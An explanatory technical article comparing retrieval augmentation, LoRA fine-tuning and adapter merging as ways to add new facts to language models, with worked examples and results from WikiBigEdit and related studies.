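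Ranking quality can decline gradually as the number of documents grows. In *As We May Search*, it fell from 0.990 at 1,000 documents to 0.910 at 100,000, on a scale where 1 means that the most relevant documents come first. The 2020 paper warns that vectors can lose some of their advantage over word matching as the index grows, but in the 2026 test the standardised difference between the two methods was smallest at 5,000 documents and largest at 500,000.

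WikiBigEdit is a hard case because many of its facts resemble each other. *HoReN* (2026), which tests a new editing method on it, reports that the locality questions lie close to the stored questions. A minimum similarity score would therefore not reliably keep the wrong entries out. He and colleagues found that questions about a different attribute of the same person, such as Leonardo DiCaprio's mother instead of his citizenship, were very similar to the stored facts. Retrieving such irrelevant entries can turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

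### When the model keeps its old answer

A model may answer from its weights even when the prompt contains the right entry. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes this contradiction between the prompt and what the model learned in training as one of three kinds of knowledge conflict. In the other two, passages in the prompt contradict each other, or the model's own knowledge is inconsistent, so that rewording a question changes the answer.

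Estimates of how often models keep the old answer vary widely. When Longpre and colleagues (2021) replaced a name in a passage with another, models kept the answer they had learned 47 percent of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) instead gave models fluent passages written to support the new answer, and the models followed them 96 percent of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence.

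Putting a bare question-answer pair in the prompt worked almost every time on WikiBigEdit's update questions, even though the pair offers no supporting evidence. Most of those updates are new facts, however, and replacing facts may be harder. The facts that most need updating are those that change, and in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), changeability was the strongest and most consistent sign that the prompt would fail to persuade a model, ahead of how well known the fact was.

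Models can also rely on a retrieved passage when they should not. In *Task Matters* (2025), passages that contradicted the models' own knowledge lowered accuracy on every kind of task that required knowledge. The passages still influenced the models when the instructions told them to answer from their own knowledge. Even a strongly worded instruction to follow or ignore a passage therefore does not guarantee that a model will do so.

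*That's Deprecated!* (2025), a study of conflicts over outdated programming code, describes a test that also works for facts. The experimenter asks a question without added text, then asks it again with the contradicting text in the prompt, and records whether the second answer matches the first answer, the text in the prompt, or neither. If a model names Tomas Reed as mayor of Varnholt both times, even with the entry about Ines Okafor in the prompt, better search will not correct the error.

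Contradictions within the document store are easier to prevent. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability* (2026) reports a stress test in which every search returned a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one. The unedited model answered 59 percent of the questions correctly. After 1,000 edits to its weights with a gentle form of LoRA training, it answered 47 percent correctly from the same documents.

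The WikiBigEdit procedure only adds entries, so if a fact changes twice, both versions stay in the store. A program could instead look for an existing entry with the same subject and relation and replace it. For relations that can have several correct objects at once, such as a person's children, it would have to keep the other entries. Adding a date to each answer would help where an old entry has to remain.

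### Checking a fact before using it

Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR), a method from He and colleagues, adds a check between the search and the answer. The search first finds the stored statements most similar to the question. The language model then receives these statements with the question and must return the one that best matches the question, or reply "no relevant fact". If it returns a statement, a second prompt contains only that statement, the question and an instruction to answer without explanation. If it finds none relevant, it answers the question without any added statement.

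They tested SCR on the chat or instruction-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, without further training. The facts came from two established test sets, WikiData-counterfact (839 facts) and ZsRE (1,301), and were deliberately false, such as DiCaprio being a citizen of Syria, so that no model could have learned them already. The models generated free-form answers, and an answer counted as correct if the reference answer appeared in its first 30 tokens. The table gives the results in percent.

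| Model and test set | Original wording | Paraphrase | Other knowledge kept | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, WikiData-counterfact | 52.3 | 53.3 | 93.9 | 25.7 |
| Llama-2, ZsRE | 79.8 | 65.2 | 99.5 | 41.1 |
| Llama-3.1, WikiData-counterfact | 92.4 | 83.6 | 98.0 | 35.3 |
| Llama-3.1, ZsRE | 78.9 | 66.6 | 98.7 | 41.3 |
| Mistral, WikiData-counterfact | 88.6 | 85.0 | 96.1 | 37.3 |
| Mistral, ZsRE | 88.2 | 78.7 | 99.3 | 48.8 |

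"Other knowledge kept" is the share of the model's previously correct answers about unaffected facts that were still correct after the update. "Consequences" covers questions that use another name for the subject, reverse the relation or require a further step of reasoning.

The models kept nearly all their other knowledge, even though many of the questions testing it concerned the same subjects as the updates. This suggests that 7-billion-parameter models can recognise most irrelevant entries when asked to. However, Llama-2 scored only 52 percent on questions in the original wording, while Llama-3.1 scored 92 percent on the same facts. The search therefore probably found the facts, and Llama-2 either rejected the right one or failed to use it.

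SCR had the best average over the four measures for every model and test set, but it was compared only with ten editing methods. He et al. did not test plain retrieval without the check, so their results don't show how much the check adds. On ZsRE with Llama-3.1, the editing method AlphaEdit came close to SCR on the direct questions, scoring 77.3 percent in the original wording and 65.2 percent on paraphrases, but it kept only 76.4 percent of the model's other knowledge.

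The stores were also several hundred times smaller than WikiBigEdit. The check can only reject wrong entries that the search returns, so SCR would probably also lose accuracy on older facts as its store grew and the search missed more of the right entries.

### Time and storage

Thede and colleagues found that retrieving two stored pairs (*k* = 2) roughly doubled the time of a forward pass, while LoRA added almost nothing. They attribute the increase to the search and the longer prompt. WikiBigEdit's questions are so short that two pairs, about 27 tokens in total, can more than double the length of the input. In a thousand-token conversation, the same pairs would add less than 3 percent. SCR takes longer because the model must generate two responses, one to choose a fact and one to answer.

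The vectors take up most of the storage. With four bytes for each number, the vectors for all of WikiBigEdit's questions need:

506,035 × 768 × 4 bytes ≈ 1.6 gigabytes

*Annoy* (2013), the blog post that introduced the program, uses the same calculation for music tracks at Spotify, where five million vectors of 40 numbers each take up 800 megabytes. The search trees add to this total. The text of the questions and answers, at 6.9 million tokens, takes up only tens of megabytes.

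An index of this size fits in a computer's ordinary memory, so it doesn't have to share the GPU's memory with the 14-gigabyte model. Storing each number in two bytes would halve the index's size. Shorter vectors would also save space but cause more false matches.

The vectors need to be computed only once for each entry. In *As We May Search*, preparing a million documents for exact search took 48 minutes on the M1. A monthly batch of 100,000 short questions should therefore take a few minutes on similar hardware, without training the language model.

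## Fine-tuning a LoRA adapter on new facts

LoRA fine-tuning avoids retrieval's search and longer prompt by training the new facts into an adapter beforehand.

### How the adapter works

Most of a language model's weights belong to linear layers, which are matrices that turn one list of numbers into another. LoRA keeps such a matrix, *W*₀, as it is and adds the scaled product of two smaller ones:

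*W* = *W*₀ + (*s*/*r*) *BA*

If *W*₀ is an *m* × *n* matrix, then *B* is *m* × *r* and *A* is *r* × *n*. The experimenter chooses the rank *r* and the scaling constant *s* (usually called alpha in software).

With *r* = 1, *B* is a single column, say (1, 2), and *A* is a single row, say (3, 0, 1). Their product has the rows (3, 0, 1) and (6, 0, 2). Both are multiples of the row in *A*, so a rank-1 adapter can add only multiples of a single row to the rows of the original matrix. Higher ranks allow more varied changes. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix in Llama-2-7B has 16.8 million entries, but a rank-4 adapter changes all of them with only 4 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 32,768 numbers.

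Training goes as follows:

1. Freeze *W*₀. Fill *A* with small random numbers and *B* with zeros, so that *BA* is zero and the model starts out unchanged.
2. Show the model a few questions with their answers and compute the *loss*, which measures how improbable the model finds the correct answers.
3. Work out how the loss depends on each number in *A* and *B*, and shift those numbers slightly in the direction that lowers it. The *learning rate* sets the size of the shift.
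4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the model has gone through the whole batch of facts, then go through it again. Each full pass is an *epoch*.
5. When the next batch of facts arrives, continue from step 2 with the same *A* and *B*.

The loss is the average of −log *p* over the tokens of the answer, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct token. If the model gives "Ines" a probability of 0.1 and then "Okafor" 0.2, the loss is (2.30 + 1.61)/2 = 1.96. If training raises the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.95, the loss falls to 0.08. The model is always given the correct preceding tokens, as in teacher-forced scoring. Fine-tuning therefore trains for almost exactly what the WikiBigEdit scores appear to measure, so its average of 52.8 percent on update questions looks even weaker.

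Thede and colleagues trained for ten epochs on each batch with a *cosine schedule*, in which the learning rate rises during a short warm-up and then falls along a cosine curve. They compared ranks 4 and 64. They don't report the learning rate, the value of *s* or which matrices had adapters.

### How many parameters per fact

The choice of matrices changes the size of the adapter about fivefold. Each of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers has four attention matrices of 4,096 × 4,096 (query, key, value and output), which bring in information from other tokens. It also has three feed-forward matrices of 4,096 × 11,008, which process each token separately. The original LoRA paper adapted only the query and value matrices, as Li and colleagues note in their survey of the method, while later work often adapts more. At rank 4, the two options come to:

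Query and value only: 32 × 2 × 4 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 2,097,152

All linear layers: 32 × 4 × [4 × (4,096 + 4,096) + 3 × (4,096 + 11,008)] = 9,994,240

The LoRA adapters have roughly 4 or 20 parameters for each of WikiBigEdit's 506,035 facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) found that neural networks can store about 2 bits per parameter. A reader on the annotation site Hypothesis recommends using this figure as a rule of thumb for whether a dataset fits a given rank.

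| Adapter | Parameters | Parameters per fact | Bits per fact, at 2 per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 4, query and value | 2.1 million | 4 | 8 |
| Rank 4, all linear layers | 10.0 million | 20 | 40 |
| Rank 64, query and value | 33.6 million | 66 | 133 |
| Rank 64, all linear layers | 159.9 million | 316 | 632 |

Picking one of seven continents takes just under 3 bits, and picking one of a million equally likely names takes about 20. A dataset full of personal names would therefore need more than 8 bits per fact, and 40 would be enough. The estimate is a rough upper bound, because the 2-bit figure describes whole networks after thorough training, and an adapter trained for ten epochs may store much less.

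### Measured capacity

Back, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, measured what LoRA adapters store in practice. They trained adapters for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on two datasets. PhoneBook pairs invented names with random phone numbers. CounterFact contains false claims, such as Paris being in Italy, that contradict what the models had already learned. They varied the adapter rank from 2 to 1,024 and the amount of training material from 1,000 to 20,000 tokens.

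At each rank, accuracy stayed high up to a certain amount of material and then dropped sharply. Higher-rank adapters stored more material before this drop, but their capacity grew more slowly than their parameter count. The amount stored per parameter peaked at low ranks, around rank 4 on both datasets.

That result suggested splitting the facts among several small adapters. Back and colleagues used a 64,000-token phone book to compare one rank-32 adapter with eight rank-4 adapters, each trained on an eighth of the entries, so both setups had the same total number of parameters. For each question, they switched on the small adapter trained on the relevant entry. The small adapters kept their high accuracy, while the large adapter and a model with the entire phone book in its prompt did not.

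The large adapter was probably not full. If each entry takes about 25 tokens, the phone book had about 2,500 numbers. Ten random digits carry about 33 bits, so the numbers total about 83,000 bits. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives the size of a rank-1 adapter on all the matrices of Llama-3.1-8B as 3 million parameters. A rank-32 adapter would have about 96 million parameters and, at 2 bits per parameter, could hold over two thousand times as much information as the phone book contained.

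Too little training is a likelier explanation. Back and colleagues list 1,500 training steps of eight examples each. Those 12,000 examples amount to about five passes through the full phone book but 37 through an eighth of it. If every small adapter received all 1,500 steps, as the listed settings suggest, the eight together had eight times the training of the large one. The capacity curves have the same problem, because adding facts without adding steps means each fact is repeated fewer times. The experiments show that a higher rank helps when the amount of training is fixed, but they probably underestimate how much an adapter can hold.

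### Choosing among many adapters

In practice, nobody knows in advance which small adapter was trained on the answer, so a program has to choose. Back and colleagues tested this on PaperQA, a set of 450 questions about the introductions of 15 recent machine-learning papers, with one adapter per paper. Results were best when each question was answered with the adapter for its own paper. When an embedding model chose the adapter by finding the paper whose text was most similar to the question, results were worse than with a single adapter trained on all 15 papers.

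A single adapter also did better than small ones on longer documents. On NarrativeQA, which asks about whole stories, Llama-3.1-8B scored 27.1 with a single adapter and 20.0 with the best-matching small one, measured by word overlap with the reference answer. On QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test, it scored 42.4 percent and 37.8 percent, respectively. Three other ways of choosing a small adapter, which use the tokens of the question, did no better overall.

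Storing each region's mayors in a separate adapter would require a search for the right adapter, much like the search in retrieval augmentation, and would fail when that search failed. If the search found the right region, the program could just as well put the stored fact in the prompt. Small adapters are more attractive when the choice of adapter is obvious, for instance when each customer has their own.

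### Why one wording per fact is not enough

A model trained on "Who is the mayor of Varnholt?" can reach the same low loss by learning who governs the town or by learning only to complete that string. Models often learn something closer to the string. They may then fail when the question changes form, as Jang and colleagues found, or when it is reversed ("Which town is Ines Okafor mayor of?"). Berglund and colleagues (2023) called the second failure the reversal curse.

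WikiBigEdit's training data has one wording per fact, and the results fit this account. LoRA fine-tuning improved on the untouched models by an average of 7.4 points on update questions, 3.9 on paraphrases and 1.5 on persona questions.

The obvious remedy is to train on several wordings of the same fact. Ovadia, Brief and colleagues tested this early on in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023). They collected Wikipedia passages about events in the United States from August to November 2023, after the models' training data ended, and used GPT-4 to help write 910 multiple-choice questions about them. They then trained three 7-billion-parameter models on the passages, either alone or with paraphrases by GPT-4 added. The table shows the models' accuracy on the questions, where guessing would score 25%.

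| | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | Orca-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.1 | 35.3 | 45.6 |
| Trained on the original passages | 50.4 | 21.9 | 51.1 |
| Trained with paraphrases | 58.8 | 39.2 | 56.6 |
| Retrieval, no training | 87.5 | 58.5 | 87.6 |

Accuracy rose with every increase in the number of paraphrases, up to ten, for all three models. Ovadia and colleagues concluded that a model must be trained on new knowledge repeatedly and in many forms. Their experiment doesn't separate the effect of repetition from that of variety, because a model given ten paraphrases of each passage also trains on far more text. O'Neill and colleagues' later work with invented facts is better evidence for variety, since varied examples helped the models much more than repetitions of a single statement.

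The study is also old, and Ovadia and colleagues don't mention LoRA. They trained the models on running text rather than on question-answer pairs, as in WikiBigEdit. Even so, their main comparison has held up well. Paraphrases improved fine-tuning, but retrieval remained far ahead.

### Raw text, questions, summaries and rewrites

Back and colleagues compared formats using rank-16 adapters and the PaperQA questions. GPT-4.1 turned each paper's introduction into question-answer pairs, summaries or full rewrites, and graded the models' answers from 0 to 10. All three formats beat the raw text. Question-answer pairs worked best, followed by summaries and then rewrites. More material of any kind gave better scores. The next table shows the results of combining formats.

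| Training material for each paper | Tokens | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 947 | 3.19 | 4.59 |
| 40 question-answer pairs | 1,401 | 5.89 | 5.41 |
| Original and 40 pairs | 1,841 | 6.30 | 5.37 |
| 8 summaries and 40 pairs | 2,995 | 6.38 | 5.66 |
| 4 rewrites and 40 pairs | 3,004 | 6.65 | 5.43 |
| All of these | 4,088 | 6.82 | 5.61 |

The question-answer pairs had an advantage in this test because it also consisted of questions. Forty questions about a text of under a thousand tokens must also cover much of the same content as the 30 test questions, even though a different model wrote the test questions. Some of the gain therefore comes from training on similar questions. Such training is useful for a system that will mostly answer short factual questions, but the scores don't show that question-answer pairs would also be best for other tasks, such as summarizing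 the paper.

Llama gained much more from the additions than Qwen did, possibly because the learning rate was too low for Qwen. The format experiments used 0.00005 for both models. When Back and colleagues searched for the best rate for Qwen3-8B in another experiment, they found 0.0005, which is ten times as high.

With 20 training pairs per paper, pairs written by GPT-4.1 gave better results than pairs written by the 8-billion-parameter models themselves, which had trouble producing 40 pairs reliably.

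A WikiBigEdit fact is a single triplet, so there is little to summarise. For the mayor of Varnholt, more useful additions would be a few rewordings of the question, the question in reverse, and a plain statement such as "Ines Okafor succeeded Tomas Reed as mayor of Varnholt". Ten extra versions of every fact would expand the dataset from 6.9 million tokens to about 76 million, and each epoch would take about eleven times as long. That is still a small training run, but Thede and colleagues did not try it. Their LoRA fine-tuning results therefore apply only to training without these extra versions, which might have narrowed the gap to retrieval on reworded questions.

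### Decline over successive batches

Fine-tuning worked reasonably well on WikiBigEdit for about the first 100,000 updates, or roughly the first three of the eight batches, which total 114,493 updates. After that, accuracy declined to the untouched models' level or below, most clearly on two-hop and locality questions.

Forgetting explains only part of this decline. The models got worse at earlier batches, but their scores also fell on the batch they had just trained on, even though they had seen it ten times in the same wording. The later batches were not noticeably harder. Thede and colleagues count 80 percent of the questions in the first batch as unsolved before updating, and between 81 and 85 percent in each of the others. So the adapter was apparently becoming harder to train.

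Mistral-7b's breakdown accounts for part of the fall in the average. The other four models' update scores, averaged over all eight batches, were still 11 to 17 points above their starting levels, but they fluctuated from batch to batch. For Llama-2-7b, the standard deviation between batches was 8.1 points, compared with 2.3 before updating.

The models forget earlier batches because the loss is computed only on the current one. Training therefore adjusts *A* and *B* to fit the current batch's facts, even if this damages the model's recall of other facts. Two remedies are to mix known facts into the training data and to apply only part of each batch's change to the weights.

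### Why rank 64 did worse than rank 4

Thede and colleagues report that a rank-4 adapter scored higher on all five question types than a rank-64 adapter, which has sixteen times as many parameters. The rank-64 adapter was also less stable and forgot more. This suggests that the smaller adapter didn't fail simply from a lack of capacity, since the larger one should then have lasted longer.

This is consistent with the finding that capacity grows with rank, because Back and colleagues trained each adapter once on a fixed set of facts and note that they did not test a continuing stream of updates. In a stream, an adapter must also retain what it has learned while training on something else. A higher-rank adapter can fit the current batch more closely, but its weights may then move further from values that suited earlier batches, and a low rank limits this movement.

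The learning rate may also have been wrong for rank 64. Thede and colleagues don't say whether they tuned it for each rank, and the effect of using one learning rate for every rank depends on how they set *s*. The product *BA* is the sum of *r* pieces, and on average each piece changes by the same amount in the first training step. If *s* stays fixed, dividing by *r* turns the sum into an average, so the initial change to the model is about the same size at every rank. Thinking Machines kept *s* at 32 and found that the best learning rate differed by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512.

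Many experimenters instead raise *s* along with the rank, so that *s*/*r* stays constant and the sum grows. The best learning rate then falls steadily as the rank rises, as *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) predicts and confirms. In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), with *s* = 2*r* and the standard Adam optimiser, the best rate fell from 0.001 at rank 4 to 0.0001 at rank 64 on a set of mathematics problems, and from 0.0007 to 0.0003 on a set of programming tasks.

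If Thede and colleagues kept *s*/*r* constant and used a learning rate that suited rank 4 for all ranks, the rate may have been two to ten times too high for rank 64, which could well produce the instability they describe. If they kept *s* fixed, using one rate for all ranks would have mattered less, and greater overwriting would be the better explanation.

High-rank adapters can perform well with suitable settings. In *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), a high-rank adapter scored 76.6 percent on a test of school mathematics with *s* = 256 and a learning rate of 0.0001. With *s* = 16, it needed a learning rate of 0.0005 to reach 76.1 percent. The best result at rank 8 was 75.5 percent. The study also recommends rank-stabilised scaling, which divides by the square root of *r* instead of *r*, to keep training signals from shrinking at high ranks.

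But tuning doesn't always favour the higher rank. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) repeated an experiment on how a preference for cats passes from one model to another through training data. The effect was strongest at medium ranks when all ranks shared one learning rate, but when the learning rate was tuned separately for each rank, it was strongest at the lowest ranks and fell steadily as rank increased. The task has little to do with learning facts, but it shows that differences between ranks at a single learning rate can be an artefact of that rate. WikiBigEdit's comparison is a good reason not to raise the rank without retuning, but it doesn't establish that rank 64 is inherently worse.

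It is also unclear which rank produced the average scores. Thede and colleagues attribute Mistral's breakdown to rank 64, but Mistral's score also collapses in their detailed table of LoRA results, which doesn't state a rank. Either Mistral broke down at rank 4 as well, or the table comes from the rank-64 run. If it comes from the rank-64 run, the average of 52.8 percent on update questions would understate performance at rank 4.

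Training a fresh adapter for ten epochs on all 506,035 facts, shuffled together, would help explain the decline. If the adapter answered most of the update questions correctly, it would have enough capacity, and the cause of the decline would be training on one batch after another. If it did badly even with a well-tuned learning rate, the cause would be too small an adapter or too little training.

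### Settings for a new run

The feed-forward matrices should have adapters. Thinking Machines compared two adapters of nearly equal size on Llama-3.1-8B. The one on the feed-forward matrices (rank 128, 240 million parameters) did clearly better than the one on the attention matrices (rank 256, 250 million). Back and colleagues found the same when training on phone numbers and counterfactual claims. Adapters on the first half of the layers generally did better than adapters on the second half. But some low-rank adapters restricted to part of the model failed to train reliably on the phone numbers, so covering all linear layers is safer.

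A rank of 8 or 16 is a reasonable starting point. Baseten (2025), a company that hosts models, found that rank 8 still matched full fine-tuning on 30,000 long examples of clinical note-taking, while rank 4 was beginning to fall behind. That task mostly involves learning a skill, and a large set of unrelated facts may need a higher rank. Back and colleagues tested two newer variants of LoRA, DoRA and PiSSA, and neither was consistently better than ordinary LoRA. With a single adapter for Llama-3.1-8B on NarrativeQA, PiSSA scored 8.6 and ordinary LoRA scored 27.1.

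The learning rate deserves the most attention. Thinking Machines found that the best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Back and colleagues tried four rates from 0.00001 to 0.0005, and the highest worked best for four of the five Qwen3 models, so an even higher one might have been better. It is worth trying several rates on the first batch, and again whenever the rank or *s* changes. Large groups of examples per training step are best avoided, because they hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning in some of Thinking Machines' experiments.

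Training loss is a poor guide to when to stop training. In Ovadia and colleagues' runs, it dropped abruptly at the start of each new epoch, a sign that the model was memorising the text. They chose their settings using paraphrases held out of training. Such paraphrases can also help set the number of epochs. After each epoch, the experimenter tests the model on held-out paraphrases of the new facts and on a sample of questions from earlier batches, and stops when the score on the new facts levels off or the score on the earlier questions begins to fall.

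## Merging LoRA adapters into the model

The merging scores for WikiBigEdit come from blending part of each batch's change into the model's weights. "Merging" can also mean combining separately trained adapters, which is a different procedure.

### Blending in one batch at a time

Thede and colleagues compute every weight of the merged model as a weighted average:

merged = *a* × base + (1 − *a*) × adapted

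"Adapted" is the weight with the newly trained adapter added in full. In the main experiment, *a* is 0.75, so the merge weight, 1 − *a*, is 0.25. If a weight is 0.40 and training would move it to 0.48, the weight after merging is 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.48 = 0.42.

One round goes as follows:

1. Attach a new adapter to the current model, with *B* at zero.
2. Train it on the batch for ten epochs, exactly as in plain fine-tuning.
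3. Multiply *B* by *A*, scale the product by *s*/*r* and then by 0.25, and add it to the frozen weights.
4. Discard the adapter and start the next batch from the new weights.

Keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights for step 3 is safer because the common 16-bit format, bfloat16, holds only two or three significant digits. Rounding to bfloat16 can erase a small change, and blending makes every change smaller.

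### Which model is the base?

From the second batch on, "base" could mean either the model just before the current batch or the original model, and the choice matters a great deal. Let *W*₀ be the original weights, *W*ᵦ the weights after batch *b*, and *D*ᵦ the full change that training on batch *b* would make.

If the base is the previous merged model, the rule becomes:

*W*ᵦ = 0.75 *W*ᵦ₋₁ + 0.25 (*W*ᵦ₋₁ + *D*ᵦ) = *W*ᵦ₋₁ + 0.25 *D*ᵦ

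After eight batches, the model's weights are *W*₀ + 0.25 (*D*₁ + *D*₂ + … + *D*₈), which includes a quarter of the change from each batch.

If the base is always the original model, the total change so far follows a different rule:

*W*ᵦ − *W*₀ = 0.25 (*W*ᵦ₋₁ − *W*₀) + 0.25 *D*ᵦ

Each new batch now reduces the changes from all earlier batches to a quarter of their previous size. The table shows the share of each batch's change that remains after all eight batches.

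| Batch | Base is the previous merged model | Base is the original model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25⁸ ≈ 0.000015 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.016 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The reported results fit much better with the previous merged model as the base than with the original model. Thede and colleagues found very little forgetting with merging, and some gains on earlier batches after training on later ones. If the original model were the base, a batch's share would fall from 0.25 to about 0.06 as soon as the next batch arrived, and its score should fall too.

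However, better memory may not explain all of the gains on earlier batches. Later batches may strengthen the model's habit of answering with a bare name, which would improve scores on earlier batches even if the model remembered no more of their facts. This habit probably also raised the locality scores.

Better evidence comes from a run with *a* = 0.5, in which scores started higher but declined over successive batches. If the base were the original model, the shares would be 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, which never add up to more than 1, so the damage should level off after a few batches. The continuing decline suggests that the changes accumulated, as they do when the base is the previous model.

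The study is also unclear about which weights it blends. Its appendix describes blending the model's weights, but its main text describes interpolating the adapter's weights. If the adapter's weights were interpolated, a single adapter could be used for all eight batches, with *A* and *B* each moving a quarter of the way towards their newly trained values. In the first batch, the product *BA* would then keep between a sixteenth and a quarter of its trained size, depending on how far *A* had moved during training. Anyone repeating the experiment should check the study's code to settle both points.

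### How much of the change to keep

Thede and colleagues tested only the two values of *a*. When they kept half of each change, scores fell over later batches, most sharply on two-hop and locality questions. Keeping a quarter gave steadier scores.

Even with a quarter, merging did worse than plain fine-tuning at first and overtook it only after about 100,000 updates, near the end of the third batch. For someone who wants to add 20,000 facts and never update the model again, the study gives little reason to prefer merging, at least for recalling those facts.

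Over all eight batches, merging led plain fine-tuning by 10.5 points on update questions. Without Mistral-7b, which broke down under fine-tuning, the lead shrinks to 5.0 points. Merging's scores also varied less between batches. For Llama-2-7b, the standard deviation of the update score was 3.1 points with merging and 8.1 with fine-tuning.

Keeping a quarter of a change is much like training more gently, so a lower learning rate, fewer epochs or a smaller *s* might have a similar effect. Thede and colleagues report no comparison with these alternatives. A fair test would adjust these settings in plain fine-tuning until its update score on the first batch matched merging's, then compare the two methods on the eighth batch.

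### Averaging or extra capacity?

Merging may also have more room to store facts than plain fine-tuning in this comparison. Plain fine-tuning uses the same rank-4 adapter throughout, so its total change to any matrix has a rank of at most 4. If merging starts each batch with a fresh adapter, it adds up eight rank-4 products, and the sum can have a rank of up to 32. With adapters on all linear layers of Llama-2-7B, merging would then train 80 million parameters instead of 10 million, or about 158 per fact instead of 20.

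If the procedure merges the adapter into the model's weights, it probably starts a new adapter after each merge, because keeping the old one would apply its change twice. New adapters could also help if the results of plain fine-tuning declined because its single adapter became harder to train.

Some evidence suggests that capacity is not the main explanation. The rank-64 adapter had more capacity than eight rank-4 adapters combined, yet it did worse than a single rank-4 adapter in plain fine-tuning, though perhaps because of its learning rate. O'Neill and colleagues added a new adapter in full for every fact, which increased the rank without any averaging, but their models still forgot heavily within twenty updates. However, those models trained on one fact at a time, which may cause more forgetting than training on tens of thousands together.

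Two additional runs would help show whether the extra capacity or the averaging preserves earlier facts. The first would train a fresh rank-4 adapter on each batch and add it in full, so capacity would grow without any averaging. The second would keep a single rank-4 adapter and blend a quarter of each change into it, which tests averaging at a fixed capacity. If only the second run retained earlier facts, averaging would be the cause.

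### Merging once with the original model

The same formula also works on a model trained without LoRA. In *Model Merging for Knowledge Editing*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained the full feed-forward weights of only the fifth layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained on each fact for up to six consecutive steps, stopping early once the loss was low enough, and went through the whole set of facts five times. They then set the smaller weight changes to zero and merged the result with the original model once.

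The table gives their scores before and after merging, in percent. "Unrelated facts" measures whether the model's answers to other questions stayed the same.

| Test set | Updated facts | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|
| WikiData, recent facts | 100.0 → 96.6 | 31.9 → 41.6 |
| WikiBio | 99.5 → 96.5 | 64.3 → 75.2 |
| WikiData, false claims | 99.1 → 84.0 | 26.4 → 42.0 |
| ZsRE | 99.8 → 97.0 | 36.7 → 26.4 |

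On the first two sets, merging lowered scores on the updated facts by about 3 points and recovered about 10 points on unrelated ones. The drop was 15 points for the false claims. These contradict what the model had learned, so a partial change may often have left the old answer more likely than the new one.

The ZsRE row is doubtful because it may compare two differently trained models. All five editing scores reported for the merged model also appear, identical to two decimal places, in a separate test of training settings, as the results of a run with three epochs of ten steps.

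Merging also reversed some of the damage that training did to general abilities. On CoQA, a test of answering questions about a text in conversation, the model's score fell from 72.6 to 63.6 with training and rose to 75.2 after merging. On the logic test LogiQA, it fell from 37.9 to 24.4 and then rose to 33.0. The results on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, are contradictory. In the main results, the trained model scored 79.0 before merging and 79.4 after, but a second table in the same paper gives 41.6 and 68.4. The original model scored 79.6, so training lowered the score by either 0.6 or 38 points.

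Fu and colleagues included LoRA only as a competing method and didn't merge its adapters. LoRA's success rate was 98.1 percent on ZsRE but 1.1 percent on the recent WikiData facts, which suggests that its settings were badly chosen. Their work supports blending a trained model with its original, but it doesn't test repeated merging over many batches.

### Combining separately trained adapters

The lecture slides *Model Merging & Patching* (Shenaj, 2026) define merging as a weighted sum of several models that share the same base, with coefficients that add up to 1. The merged model therefore equals the base plus a weighted sum of each model's changes to it.

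**Averaging** gives every adapter the same weight:

1. Multiply out each adapter's *B* and *A*, including the factor *s*/*r*.
2. Add the products and divide by the number of adapters.
3. Add the result to the original weights.

The drawback is dilution. If an adapter for Varnholt's region is averaged with nineteen others, the model keeps only 5 percent of its change.

Averaging the *A* matrices and the *B* matrices separately produces another small adapter, but the result differs from the average of the products *BA*. Take two rank-1 adapters for a 2 × 2 matrix. The first has the column *B*₁ = (1, 0) and the row *A*₁ = (1, 0), and the second has *B*₂ = (0, 1) and *A*₂ = (0, 1).

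| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| *B*₁*A*₁ | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| *B*₂*A*₂ | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Average of the products | 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.5 |
| Product of the averages | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |

Multiplying the averages also pairs *B*₁ with *A*₂ and *B*₂ with *A*₁, which were never trained together. It can erase a change that both adapters make. If *B*₂ = −*B*₁ and *A*₂ = −*A*₁, the products *B*₁*A*₁ and *B*₂*A*₂ are identical, but the average of the *B* matrices and the average of the *A* matrices are both zero.

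**Concatenation** keeps the products exact without writing out a full matrix:

1. Multiply each *B* by the weight its adapter should have.
2. Place the *B* matrices side by side and stack the *A* matrices on top of one another.
3. Use the two larger matrices as a single adapter.

In the example, the new *B* has rows (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5), and the new *A* has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their product is the true average. The ranks add up, so eight rank-4 adapters make one adapter of rank 32.

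This is another way to store a model that was blended batch by batch, provided the base was always the previous merged model. The original weights stay unchanged, and each of the eight adapters is scaled by 0.25. Removing one batch's adapter would remove most of that batch's facts, but later adapters were trained with it in place and may work less well without it.

**TIES**, which Yadav and colleagues introduced in 2023, tries to prevent adapters from cancelling each other out:

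1. In each change, keep the largest entries and set the rest to zero.
2. For each position in the matrix, add up the remaining entries and note whether the total is positive or negative.
3. Average only the entries that have that sign, ignoring zeros.
4. Scale the result and add it to the original weights.

**DARE**, from Yu and colleagues (2024), relies on chance:

1. In each change, set a random share *p* of the entries to zero.
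2. Divide the remaining entries by 1 − *p*, so that the expected value of each entry stays the same.
3. Combine the thinned changes by averaging, or by TIES.

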